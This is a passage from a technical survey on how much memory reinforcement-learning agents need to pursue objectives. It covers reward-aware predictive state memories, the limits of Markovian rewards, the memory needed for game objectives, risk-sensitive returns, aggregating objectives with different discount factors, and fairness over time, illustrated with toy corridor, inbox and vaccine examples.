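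| Policy | By the true reward | By the substitute reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle between the ends | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Move at random | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Park at one end | 0.6 | 9.1 |

The two rewards rank the three policies in opposite orders. The agent pursues a proxy objective because it has too little memory. Its memory merges situations that the objective treats differently, so it plans for an average over them. This leads it to park, even though nobody asked for parking or made a mistake in writing the reward. A more capable planner would only find the parking plan more reliably.

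A more complicated formula for the reward would not help either. When the agent arrives at the left end without a load, its next action earns a point. One step later it is still there but has a load, and its next action earns nothing. Its predictive state is the same both times, so no function of that state can give both rewards.

Baisero and Amato get the value 0.5 by weighting errors in all states equally, because they assume no knowledge of which histories will occur. A learner that kept re-estimating the reward while staying at the left end would soon find that it earns no reward there, and would leave. The proxy objective therefore depends partly on the data, but with any data the agent must assign the same reward whether or not it carries a load. Even with a correct reward signal during training, it could not shuttle properly, because in the middle cell it has to choose a direction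 without knowing which end it last visited. According to a comment in the problem's source file, one bit of memory is enough to act optimally. The agent can use that bit to record the last end it visited.

The email assistant's confirmation bit could be lost in the same way. If the user complains only about deletions they did not authorise, the test "delete, then receive a complaint" has different probabilities before and after a confirmation, so a predictive memory must keep the bit. But if the user never notices the missing messages, and nothing else the assistant sees depends on the confirmation, every test has the same probability whether or not the user confirmed. The memory can then drop the bit, even though the user would object just as strongly if they knew. Memories built for prediction are therefore least reliable for harms that nobody discovers.

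### How often the condition fails

Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard test problems, 60 of them from a public collection, and found that eight fail the condition. In each of the eight, the largest error in the substitute reward was between 0.5 and 1.33 times the largest true reward, so the error was substantial in every failing problem.

Baisero and Amato could compute the best plans for six of the eight problems. In five of these, the plan for the substitute reward did worse by the true reward than the best plan. It earned 0 instead of about 49 in a version of the tiger problem, 0 instead of 3.3 in a problem about painting parts, and 6.5 instead of 7.1 in another. In the sixth problem, every policy earned 0.4, although the relative error in the reward was 0.75. The corridor was the only problem in which the plan did worse than random moves. Baisero and Amato caution that a small error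 in the reward can change the plan greatly and a large one can leave it unchanged.

Researchers wrote these problems to test planning algorithms, so the share that fails, about one in eight, is weak evidence of how often people's objectives depend on things an agent cannot observe.

### Adding reward to the predictions

Baisero and Amato fix this by having the memory predict rewards as well as observations. They define an intent as a test followed by one more action. The value of an intent is the probability that the test succeeds, multiplied by the expected reward of the final action if it does. "Go left, see 'loading', then go right" is an intent in the corridor. In the second cell, its value is 1 if the agent has no load and 0 if it has one, so intents distinguish situations that no test can.

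They also add a dummy action that the agent can never take and whose reward is always 1. An intent that ends in the dummy action has the same value as the test that precedes that action, so the same list can hold both rewards and ordinary predictions. As before, the designer looks for core intents whose outcome vectors are not weighted sums of one another, and the agent updates their values by a rule of the same form. There are never more core intents than hidden states.

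In the corridor, this memory holds nine numbers, compared with five core tests. Three of the four extra numbers separate having a load from not having one in the three middle cells, and the fourth represents the true reward at the ends. The agent needs only a single bit to act, but the memory holds much more because it lets the agent forecast observations and rewards under any plan, including bad ones. In all six problems for which Baisero and Amato could compute plans, agents with this memory matched the best plan's return to within sampling error.

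Earlier researchers instead made the reward one of the agent's observations, so any memory that predicts all observations must also predict rewards. Poupart and Boutilier (2002) present a method for compressing belief states in *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, and note that a similar algorithm based on predicting observations works if rewards are functions of observations.

Baisero and Amato object that this changes the problem. They regard a reward as a way to rank behaviour, not as part of the agent's world. The reward is often available during training but not afterwards, and an agent that sees it can use it as information. An email assistant that saw a penalty after every wrong deletion could delete one message to find out whether it had permission, instead of remembering whether the user had confirmed. After training, when nobody supplies the penalties, it could no longer check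 this way, and it would have had no reason to learn to remember the confirmation. The intent method avoids this because the agent updates its memory only from actions and ordinary observations. The designer uses the reward to decide what that memory must contain.

### Predictions that no objective needs

Memories built for prediction can also be far too large. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) uses the street game Three Card Monte as an example. A dealer shows the player which of three cards is the ace, turns the cards face down and repeatedly swaps two of them. The player wins by pointing to the ace when the dealer stops.

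The player needs a memory with only three values, one for each position of the ace, and updates it after every swap. But a memory that predicts every observation must also predict the dealer's next swap. If the dealer repeats a fixed sequence of 20 swaps, with no shorter pattern inside it, the memory must record both the ace's position and the place in the sequence, which takes 3 × 20 = 60 values. A human dealer's habits may be much harder to model. Removing irrelevant detail such as the crowd and the weather from the observations does not solve this, because the player has to see the swaps to follow the ace. Talvitie and Singh instead use a model that takes the swaps as input without trying to predict them. However, a designer must first specify which predictions matter, and their method does not address how to choose them.

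Poupart and Boutilier derive the necessary predictions from the reward. Their method starts with the reward column and computes how the expected reward one step later depends on the current state, for each action and observation. It keeps each new column that is not a weighted sum of those it already has, and repeats until it finds no more. The result is the smallest linear memory from which the agent can compute both the current reward and the memory's own next value. In a coffee-delivery problem with 32 hidden states, seven numbers replaced the 32-entry belief with no loss. Poupart and Boutilier also show that a lossless reduction almost never exists for a problem with randomly chosen numbers, so it depends on structure in the task. *Finding Approximate POMDP solutions Through Belief Compression* (2011) credits the method with distinguishing only beliefs that differ in value, but argues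 that linear compression will not scale to larger problems.

*Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (Brodu, 2009) starts from causal states instead and merges those that lead to the same decision under a given payoff. This removes predictions that don't affect any decision. But merging can only discard information, so it cannot restore a fact that the causal states leave out. In the card game, merging could discard the dealer's habits and keep the ace. In the corridor, it would start from the five cells and could not recover the load.

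### Learned predictive memories

Recent systems learn their memories with neural networks, and many learn to predict the memory's own next value instead of the next observation. Taken alone, this goal has a trivial solution. As Ni and colleagues point out in their 2024 work, a memory that never changes predicts itself perfectly. They therefore pair self-prediction with a second requirement. One option is to predict the reward directly. Another is to learn the optimal long-run value Q(m, a) of each action a at each memory value m. They prove that this second option also preserves the reward, because the agent can recover it as

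reward = Q(m, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action at the next memory value).

The first term includes all reward from the current step onward, and the second removes the reward from later steps. Like Baisero and Amato, Ni and colleagues assume that the agent cannot see rewards while it acts.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, tested what each requirement contributes. They trained a network to turn an image into a vector and to predict the next vector from the current one and an action. Each image showed between zero and eight objects, and each action added or removed one. The reward was 1 only at one particular count. The objects' shape and colour stayed fixed within an episode, while their positions changed at random.

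| What the network learned to predict | What its vectors distinguished |
|---|---|
| Only its own next vector | Nothing: all images had nearly the same vector |
| Only the reward | Roughly three ranges of counts |
| Both | All nine counts, but not shape, colour or position |

The reward takes only two values, yet the network needed nine classes, because images with different counts require different sequences of additions and removals to reach the target. Partition refinement uses the same reasoning, and Yu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained network of this kind must separate every pair of images that partition refinement separates. The proof applies to deterministic worlds in which the current image contains everything relevant, so it does not show that the network would remember a fact no longer visible. It also does not guarantee that the network discards irrelevant detail,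 and in their experiments compact clusters sometimes spread out again during training.

Some work from 2026 still leaves reward out. *VJEPA* (2026) describes its model as a neural form of predictive state, learned without access to rewards and suitable for control. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) forces all predictions to pass through the memory, and counts the memory as sufficient exactly when those predictions are accurate without the history. By that standard, a memory of the agent's cell would be sufficient in the corridor. Other systems include reward. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes Masked World Models, which learns to reconstruct images and predict reward so that it retains information relevant to the task.

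Adding reward prediction does not make the memory keep facts that people care about but the written reward function omits. For example, if people had cared about colour in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the network trained on both goals would still have lost information about colour.

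## Which objectives can be pursued without the past, and what the others need

The corridor agent needed memory because it could not see whether it was carrying a load. An agent that sees the whole current state can forget everything else if its objective is to maximise the expected discounted sum of Markovian rewards. Past rewards add a fixed amount to the total, and future rewards depend on the past only through the current state. Two histories that end in the same state therefore have the same best continuation. If the task has a deadline, the state must also include the time left.

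This argument fails if an earlier event changes what counts as a good next step, because the past then does more than add a fixed amount to the total. It also fails if people care about something other than the average total, such as the chance of a very bad one.

### Objectives that no Markovian reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express with a Markovian reward. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. For each type, they found tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

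Their main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Suppose, for instance, that an inbox holds two copies of a message and the user wants to keep exactly one. The assistant deals with the copies in turn, and the state records only which copy it is looking at. Let K₁ and D₁ be the rewards for keeping and deleting the first copy, and K₂ and D₂ the discounted rewards for the second. To express the task, the acceptable totals

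K₁ + D₂ and D₁ + K₂

must both be higher than the unacceptable totals

K₁ + K₂ and D₁ + D₂.

But the two acceptable totals add up to K₁ + D₁ + K₂ + D₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones.

A designer can still get acceptable behaviour from an assistant with no memory by giving it one point for keeping the first copy and one for deleting the second. But this reward ranks the other acceptable course, deleting the first copy and keeping the second, below both mistakes. If the assistant deletes the first copy by accident, it will then delete the second, and the user will lose the message. An assistant that remembers whether it deleted the first copy, which takes one bit, can avoid this.

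Abel and colleagues drew random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small worlds that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could express only some of these tasks. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but the designer must know how the environment works to use it. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

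Using more than one reward can help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) expresses the two-state task with two rewards, each with a minimum discounted total. Each use of the second action earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the minimums are 2 and −8. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always uses the second action gets totals of 10 and −10, so it misses the second minimum. An agent that never uses it gets 0 on both and misses the first. An agent that uses it in only one of the two states passes.

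Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies as the objective does. They argue that learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex world, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. They find that Markovian rewards can meet this standard for almost none of the objectives in three broad classes.

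The first class combines several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can replace them only if the objective is a weighted sum. No such reward can therefore express strict priorities, maximising the lowest of several totals, or maximising one total while keeping another above a minimum. Skalse and Abate suggest that these objectives may need memory, because an agent that can add to only one total at a time may need to know which is behind. The agent does need to know this if the totals must balance in every run. If only the expected totals matter, it can toss a fair coin at each step to choose which total to add to, and remember nothing. More generally, for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy with random choices has the same expected discounted totals. An agent can therefore sometimes pursue an objective without memory even when no Markovian reward expresses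 it.

Another class of objectives concerns risk. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable courses of events the same way, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by writing a second reward whose total is, say, the logarithm of the first reward's total. They note an exception for tree-shaped worlds, where the agent can reach each state in only one way, so the state already records the whole past.

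Skalse and Abate's remaining class, modal objectives, covers instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise entering them, but no single reward works in every environment. An agent that knows its environment can follow this instruction without remembering the past, but one that is still exploring must remember what it has learned, such as which doors lock behind it.

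### When preferences amount to a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start instead from people's preferences and ask what conditions make them equivalent to a reward. The preferences are between lotteries, each of which gives every possible history some probability. Four of the conditions are the standard ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

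- People can compare any two lotteries, though they may be indifferent between them.
- If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which they prefer.
- If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these conditions guarantee that we can assign each history h a utility u(h) so that people prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings, but that reward may depend on the entire history.

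To make it Markovian, Bowling and colleagues add a condition on time. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let tA and tB be the same futures with a step t put in front of both. In terms of utility, the condition is

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may vary with the step. A shared first step may thus make the choice between A and B matter less, but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some Markovian reward r gives

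u(th) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and history h.

The user's preferences about the two copies of the message violate the condition on time. The user prefers that the assistant delete the second copy if it kept the first, but keep the second if it deleted the first. The first step therefore reverses the user's preference about the second, which no value of γ(t) between 0 and 1 allows.

Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and a partly different group later resolved this kind of counterexample by building a richer state. In the inbox example, the designer can add a bit that records whether the first copy is gone. The reward can then give one point for deleting the second copy if the first remains, or for keeping it if the first is gone. This reward is Markovian and expresses the task exactly.

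The reply moves the difficulty from the reward to the state. Some state always works, because every reward is Markovian if the state is the full history. The hard part is knowing which facts about the past the state must contain. The Myhill–Nerode classes determine this for an exactly stated objective, but when nobody has written the objective down, the designer has to guess.

A richer state also can't fix violations of the other four conditions, because those conditions already apply to complete histories. For example, Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected total while keeping another above a minimum can violate the condition on mixtures.

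Abel and colleagues also give a counterexample in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people judge policies only by the histories they produce. That assumption may not always hold, since a user may distrust an assistant that would delete messages without permission, even if it never gets the chance.

### Why acting can need less memory than scoring

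Scoring the confirmation rule requires a memory that distinguishes "not authorised", "authorised" and "violated". An assistant that obeys the rule never reaches "violated", so it can act correctly with only the other two values. But if it stores only those two and breaks the rule by accident, it can't report this later.

No finite memory is enough, in general, to score the version in which each confirmation covers one deletion. But if the person confirms one deletion at a time and the assistant always carries it out before asking again, there is never more than one unused confirmation, so two memory values are enough.

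If the assistant only had to avoid unauthorised deletions, it would need no memory, since it could comply by never deleting anything. It needs the confirmation bit because the user also wants it to delete the messages once they have confirmed.

### The memory of an objective in games

Computer scientists have studied how much memory an agent needs by modelling the agent and its surroundings as two players in a game. The agent is usually called Eve, and the other player, Adam, controls everything that she does not. The players move a token along the edges of a graph, and each edge has a label for the event it represents. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge from there. Play goes on forever, and Eve wins if the infinite sequence of labels meets the objective. Adam tries to prevent this.

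The memory of an objective is the smallest number k such that, in every game Eve can win, she can win with k memory values. She always sees the current position, so k = 1 means that she doesn't need to remember anything about the past. Because k must be enough for every environment in which success is possible, an agent in a particular environment may need less memory.

Parity objectives need no memory, so Eve can make the same choice every time she reaches a given position, whatever has happened before. In a parity objective, each event has a number, and Eve wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, if a backup is 0, an error is 1 and everything else is 2, Eve wins if she keeps making backups for ever or if errors eventually stop.

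The objective "visit both A and B infinitely often" needs two memory values. Suppose a central position has one edge to A and one to B, and A and B each lead straight back to it. Eve visits only one of them if she always makes the same choice at the centre, but she can alternate if she remembers which she visited last. She could also toss a coin each time and visit both infinitely often with probability one, but the standard definition requires certainty.

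In this example, Eve needs more memory values than there are Myhill–Nerode classes. No finite history affects whether she will visit both places infinitely often from now on, so all histories belong to one class. For objectives that depend on an infinite future, the classes don't record an agent's progress through each round. The agent can instead use the states of a parity automaton, which reads the events, outputs numbers and judges them by the parity rule. For A and B, the automaton needs two states, one for each place Eve might have to visit next.

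A parity automaton for the objective always provides enough memory to act, but may provide more than necessary. In *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, Casares and Ohlmann (2025) show how to compute the smallest number of memory states needed for any omega-regular objective, meaning one that a finite parity automaton can recognise. Nobody knew before whether an algorithm could do this. They also show that the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a correct answer quickly when given suitable evidence, though finding that evidence may take a long time.

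Roughly, the test divides the automaton's states into k groups and checks whether the states within each group can be ranked from better to worse. The agent doesn't need to tell apart two states in the same group, because a plan that works from the worse one also works from the better one. Under the confirmation rule, for example, the assistant may do anything with permission that it may do without it, so the bare prohibition needs no memory in any environment where the assistant can obey it.

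The amount of memory an agent needs also depends on what information it can use to update that memory. A reward machine updates its state only from event labels. Casares and Ohlmann note that an agent restricted in this way may need exponentially more memory values than one that can also use the exact moves.

Keeping track of visits to many places can also require many more states. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, study games in which some moves are random. For an objective with k targets, they add one bit per target to the state to record whether the agent has reached it, which multiplies the number of states by 2ᵏ.

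In an easy environment, an agent can visit k places in a fixed order and remember only which comes next, which takes k values. A harder environment can require exponentially many values. Suppose the agent must visit ten places, and it first passes through five of them at random. It then reaches a hall with one door to each possible group of five places, and can go through only one. To visit all ten, it must choose the door to the five it missed. The missed five could be any of 252 groups, each with its own door, so the agent's memory needs at least 252 values.

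### Risk and running totals

An agent that cares about risk may need to remember how well it has done so far. Suppose its first step earns 0 or 10 points, each with probability one half, and leads to the same state either way. It then chooses between a safe 5 points and a gamble that yields 11 points or nothing, again with equal probability. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Average total | Chance of at least 11 points | Average of the worst three quarters of outcomes |
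|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 10 | 50% | 8.3 |
| Always gamble | 10.5 | 50% | 7.0 |
| Gamble after 0, play safe after 10 | 10.25 | 75% | 8.7 |
| Play safe after 0, gamble after 10 | 10.25 | 25% | 6.7 |

An agent that maximises the average total should always gamble, so it needs no memory. The third policy is best by both other measures, but only an agent that remembers the first result can follow it. Choosing at random cannot replace that memory, since an agent without memory has exactly a 50% chance of reaching 11 points whatever the probability q with which it gambles. This is because gambling more often helps after a 0 as much as it hurts after a 10.

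Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, worked out what an agent must remember to improve its worst outcomes. For rewards, their method uses the fact that the average of the worst fraction α of totals equals the largest value, over all targets c, of

c − (expected shortfall below c) / α.

For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall, which it can do if it remembers how far it still is from the target. The designer solves this problem for every starting target and then picks the best one.

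In the example, α is 0.75 and the best target is 15. After a first result of 0, the agent is 15 short of the target. Playing safe leaves it 10 short, while gambling leaves it 15 or 4 short, which averages 9.5, so it should gamble. After a first result of 10, the agent is 5 short. Playing safe leaves no shortfall, while gambling leaves it 2.5 short on average, so it should play safe. The average shortfall over both cases is 4.75, and 15 − 4.75/0.75 is about 8.7, as in the table.

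Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs only the current state and the remaining distance to the target. With discounting, it must also divide that distance by the discount factor after each step, because later rewards count for less. They tried the method on a repeated casino game, where more cautious settings narrowed the range of final outcomes and made ruin less likely.

Later work extends the same idea to other objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds the remaining target to the state so that the agent can control the probability of missing a threshold. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost to handle a broader class of risk measures applied to the total cost of a run.

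Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's stock. They update it by

new stock = (old stock + latest reward) / γ,

and let the designer choose its starting value. In tasks with a fixed maximum length and no discounting, the state and the stock are enough to maximise the expected value of any function of the total. Such functions include the chance of passing a threshold and the distance from a target. In one experiment, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and then made it aim for different final scores by changing only its starting stock.

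Without stock, the range is much narrower. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined exactly which measures of the total standard step-by-step planning can optimise. As Ávila Pires and colleagues summarise the result, these are the exponential utilities, in tasks of limited length without discounting. They work because

e^(past + future) = e^past × e^future.

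The past only multiplies the result by a positive number, so it never changes which action is best. For most other functions, it can.

Even with the right memory, an agent can fail if it plans badly. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a task in which the objective is to finish with a total above zero. At each step, the agent can either take one point and stop, or wait. Waiting always looks as good as taking the point, because a point taken later still makes the total positive. An agent that breaks these ties in favour of waiting will wait forever and earn nothing.

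### What common aims require

The table shows how many memory values some common aims require, assuming the agent sees the current state but that state reveals nothing about the past. "Up to" marks the number needed in the most demanding environments.

| Aim | What the agent must remember | Values needed to act | Values needed to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal once | Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Do k steps in order | How many it has done | Up to k | k + 1 |
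| Visit k places in any order | Which it has visited | Up to 2ᵏ − 1 | 2ᵏ |
| Delete when permitted, and only then | Whether permission is in force | 2 | 3 |
| Achieve as much as possible within a budget of B units | How much it has spent | Up to B + 1 | B + 2 |
| Avoid a total below c points | How many points it has | Up to c | c + 1 |

The second row assumes that steps done out of order are harmless. The budget row assumes a limit that holds in every run. If spending only has to stay within the budget on average, an agent that chooses at random in the right proportions needs no memory. The last row assumes that each step adds a whole number of points and never subtracts any, so the agent can stop counting at c. If steps can also subtract points, the number of values may grow with the length of the task.

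When an agent has several aims at once, it may also have to remember which ones it has completed, because it still has the others to pursue. Doing k steps in order can then take k + 1 memory values instead of k, and visiting k places in any order can take 2ᵏ. Multiplying these counts across all the aims gives enough values to pursue them together. An assistant that must do five steps in order, delete only with permission and stay within a budget of 100 units needs at most 6 × 2 × 101 = 1,212 values, which fit in 11 bits. If it must also visit 20 places in any order, it needs at most about 1.3 billion values, which still fit in 31 bits.

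## Memory for serving several people fairly and over time

An agent that serves several people can weight each person's reward and add the results. If all the rewards are Markovian and share one discount factor, the sum is also Markovian, so an agent that sees the current state needs no memory. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that this no longer holds when people discount the future at different rates.

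### An agent that never starts work

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses to work or play at each step. Playing earns 0.5 on one objective, whose discount factor is 0.5 because play matters mostly today. Working earns 0.3 on another, whose discount factor is 0.9 because work tomorrow is worth nearly as much as work today. The two objectives could belong to one person or to two people who share the agent. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

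| Plan | Total from play | Total from work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. Playing k steps from now is worth 0.5 × 0.5ᵏ, and working at that step is worth 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ. Playing is worth more now (0.5 against 0.3), but working is worth more one step later (0.27 against 0.25) and at every step after that.

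An agent without memory can't carry out this plan. At the next step it repeats the calculation, again finds that playing once and then working is best, and plays again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent plays with probability q at every step, its expected totals add up to q + 3(1 − q), which is at most 3.00. When the objectives share a discount factor, random choices can always match the expected totals achieved with memory, but they can't here, where the discount factors differ.

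### Why fixed weights cannot work

The trouble doesn't come from this particular way of adding. Pitis looks for a joint objective that meets four conditions:

- The individual objectives and the joint objective all satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- All of them are dynamically consistent, meaning that if one plan for tomorrow is better than another when judged today, it is also better when judged tomorrow.
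- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the joint objective.
- The method works for any individual objectives that meet the first two conditions, and each person's objective can affect the result.

The third condition mentions only indifference, which leaves the joint objective free to count a malicious person's wishes against them.

Pitis proves that no joint objective meets all four conditions if preferences about the future must not depend on the past. The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and the condition on indifference, the joint value V must be a weighted sum of the individual values, apart from a constant:

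V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂.

Suppose the agent takes some action now and then follows one of two plans. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which one plan is better than the other for each person, measured from the next step. The immediate reward is the same under both plans, so the differences measured from now are γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂. The joint difference is therefore

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

Dynamic consistency also gives the joint objective its own discount factor γ for this step. Applying γ to the joint difference at the next step gives

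γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

These two expressions must be equal for every pair of plans. If only person 1 is indifferent between the plans, then D₁ = 0, so γ must equal γ₂. If only person 2 is indifferent, γ must equal γ₁. For some individual objectives, both kinds of pair exist, so γ₁ and γ₂ would have to be equal, but people can discount at different rates.

### Weights that change with the history

The proof uses the same weights at both steps. If the weights may change, the two expressions agree whenever the new weights w₁′ and w₂′ satisfy

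γw₁′ = γ₁w₁ and γw₂′ = γ₂w₂.

After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides the result by γ. Pitis proves that a joint objective with these weights meets all four conditions.

In the example, both weights start at 1. After one play, and with γ set to 1, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Always working from then on is worth

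0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70,

while playing once more and then working is worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68.

The agent therefore starts work, as it had planned.

This memory holds only one number per objective, however long the history. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, those numbers depend only on how many steps have passed. To act well in the example, the agent only needs to remember whether the first step is over, which takes one bit. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and the action, and the numbers then depend on what happened as well as on how many steps have passed.

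### Whether early preferences should rule later ones

The four conditions do not determine the joint discount factor γ. A designer could use the highest individual discount factor, or choose γ so that the weights always add up to 1. Pitis regards the choice of γ as an ethical question and leaves it open. Under the basic rule, the choice does not affect what the agent does, because dividing all the weights by the same number does not change its decisions.

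A more serious objection is that dynamic consistency favours whoever was more patient at the start, because the preferences held at the first step govern every later step. Suppose the play objective is Bob's and the work objective is Alice's. After ten steps, Bob's objective has about 0.3% of the weight of Alice's. Bob may want to play as much then as he did at the first step, but the agent almost ignores him because at the first step he hardly cared about a time so far off.

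Pitis accepts this objection and argues that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. But treating every step alike also has a drawback. The best policy that never changes is to always work, which is worth 3.00 from every step. Playing once at the start would raise the value at the first step to 3.20 without lowering it at any later step.

One compromise is to reset the weights to their starting values every N steps. The agent then plays once every N steps and must count the steps in between. The other, which Pitis calls historical discounting, gradually replaces the old weights:

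new weight = η × (old weight × own discount factor / γ) + (1 − η) × starting weight.

This is the basic rule when η = 1, and the agent has no memory when η = 0. If γ is 0.9, an agent with η above 0.9 plays once and then works, one with η = 0.8 plays twice, and one with η below 0.6 plays forever. γ now matters because it affects how the old weights compare with the starting weights. If γ is 1, the agent plays forever whenever η is below about 0.67.

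Pitis also tried historical discounting when preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the preferences shift from play at any time to play only after a long break. The last column of the table gives each course of action's value under the preferences held at the first step.

| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
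| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the agent loses almost nothing under the original preferences and still adapts to the new ones, though this takes about 50 steps.

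### Judging fairness along the way

Pitis's weights determine how much each person's future counts, but they don't record what each person has already received. In *Remembering to Be Fair* (2024), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that fairness often depends on what people have received and when.

Their example is a programme with 80,000 doses of vaccine for countries A and B. Under one plan, A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B receives 20,000 in each of the next two. Under the other, both countries receive 10,000 doses every month. Each country ends with 40,000 doses either way. But under the first plan, A is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three, and people in B may fall ill while they wait.

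To define fairness over time, Alamdari and colleagues use a status function, which gives each person or group a number for any history, such as the doses received so far. Another function turns these numbers into a fairness score. They then distinguish several kinds of fairness by when the score counts:

- Long-term fairness counts only the score at the end.
- Periodic fairness counts the score every p steps.
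- Anytime fairness counts the score at every step.
- Bounded fairness counts the score at moments that depend on events, such as each time the programme has delivered another million doses.

The first vaccine plan is fair in the long term but not at monthly checks. A designer who wants more than long-term fairness must also decide how to combine the scores, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest.

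Combining scores can lose information about who was ahead. If A leads for a year and B then leads by as much for a year, some people would say the two years balance out, but a score that measures the size of the gap is equally bad in both years. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider adding up, for each person, how far their status was above or below the average at each step. This needs more memory, because the agent must keep a running sum for each person as well as their current status.

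### When a finite memory can track fairness

Alamdari and colleagues prove in two theorems that a finite memory, combined with the current state, can determine everyone's status if and only if the status function takes finitely many values and the histories that give each value form a regular class. Reward machines have the same regularity requirement.

If the condition holds, a designer can build one automaton for each possible value of the status and run them together. After any history, exactly one automaton accepts, and its value is the current status. The memory is the combined state of all the automata. Conversely, suppose some finite memory is enough. Each pair of a world state and a memory value can then serve as one state of an automaton. There are finitely many pairs, so the status has finitely many values. Marking the pairs that give a particular value as accepting produces an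 automaton that recognises the histories with that value.

A plain count of what each person has received fails the condition because it can grow without limit. A yes-or-no check of whether two people have received equal numbers also fails, because one person's lead can grow without limit.

A time limit bounds the memory the agent needs. If a shop hands out at most 100 doughnuts to five customers, there are about 97 million possible sets of counts, so the agent can store the current set in 27 bits. A policy that never lets either of two people get more than K items ahead also bounds the memory needed to track the lead, because the lead then has only 2K + 1 possible values, however long the agent runs.

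For periodic fairness, the agent also needs to know when the next check is due. If checks come every p steps, it can use a counter modulo p, which has p values. Two histories with the same status but different counter values need separate memory values, because one will reach a check at a step when the other does not. A daily process with a check every 30 days may need up to 30 times as many memory values as one with a check every day.

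An agent may need to know more than everyone's current status to choose well. If its objective is the lowest score over time, it may also have to remember the lowest score so far, because later scores can't raise that minimum.

### What agents learned with different memories

Alamdari and colleagues tested several memories in two simulations. In one, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps, and a server gives it to one of five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. The server earns nothing for a wasted doughnut. Otherwise, its reward is

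log(n₁ + 1) + log(n₂ + 1) + … + log(n₅ + 1),

where nᵢ is the number of doughnuts that customer i has received. A customer's first doughnut adds 0.69 to this sum and the tenth adds only 0.10, so the server does best by serving whoever has had least.

In the other simulation, a bank grants loans over 40 steps to four applicants in two groups. At the start, applicants in one group repay with probability 0.5 and those in the other with probability 0.9. Each repayment raises that applicant's probability by 0.1 and each default lowers it by 0.1, within limits. The reward at each step is minus the difference between the two groups' loan totals so far. The bank is also penalized heavily if it ends with a profit margin below 10%, so it can't ignore who is likely to repay.

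| Agent | Memory for doughnuts | Memory for loans |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Each customer's count | Each group's count |
| Min | Counts minus the smallest count | Counts minus the smaller count |
| Reset | Counts, set to zero whenever all are equal | Not tested |
| Recurrent network | A learned vector | A learned vector |
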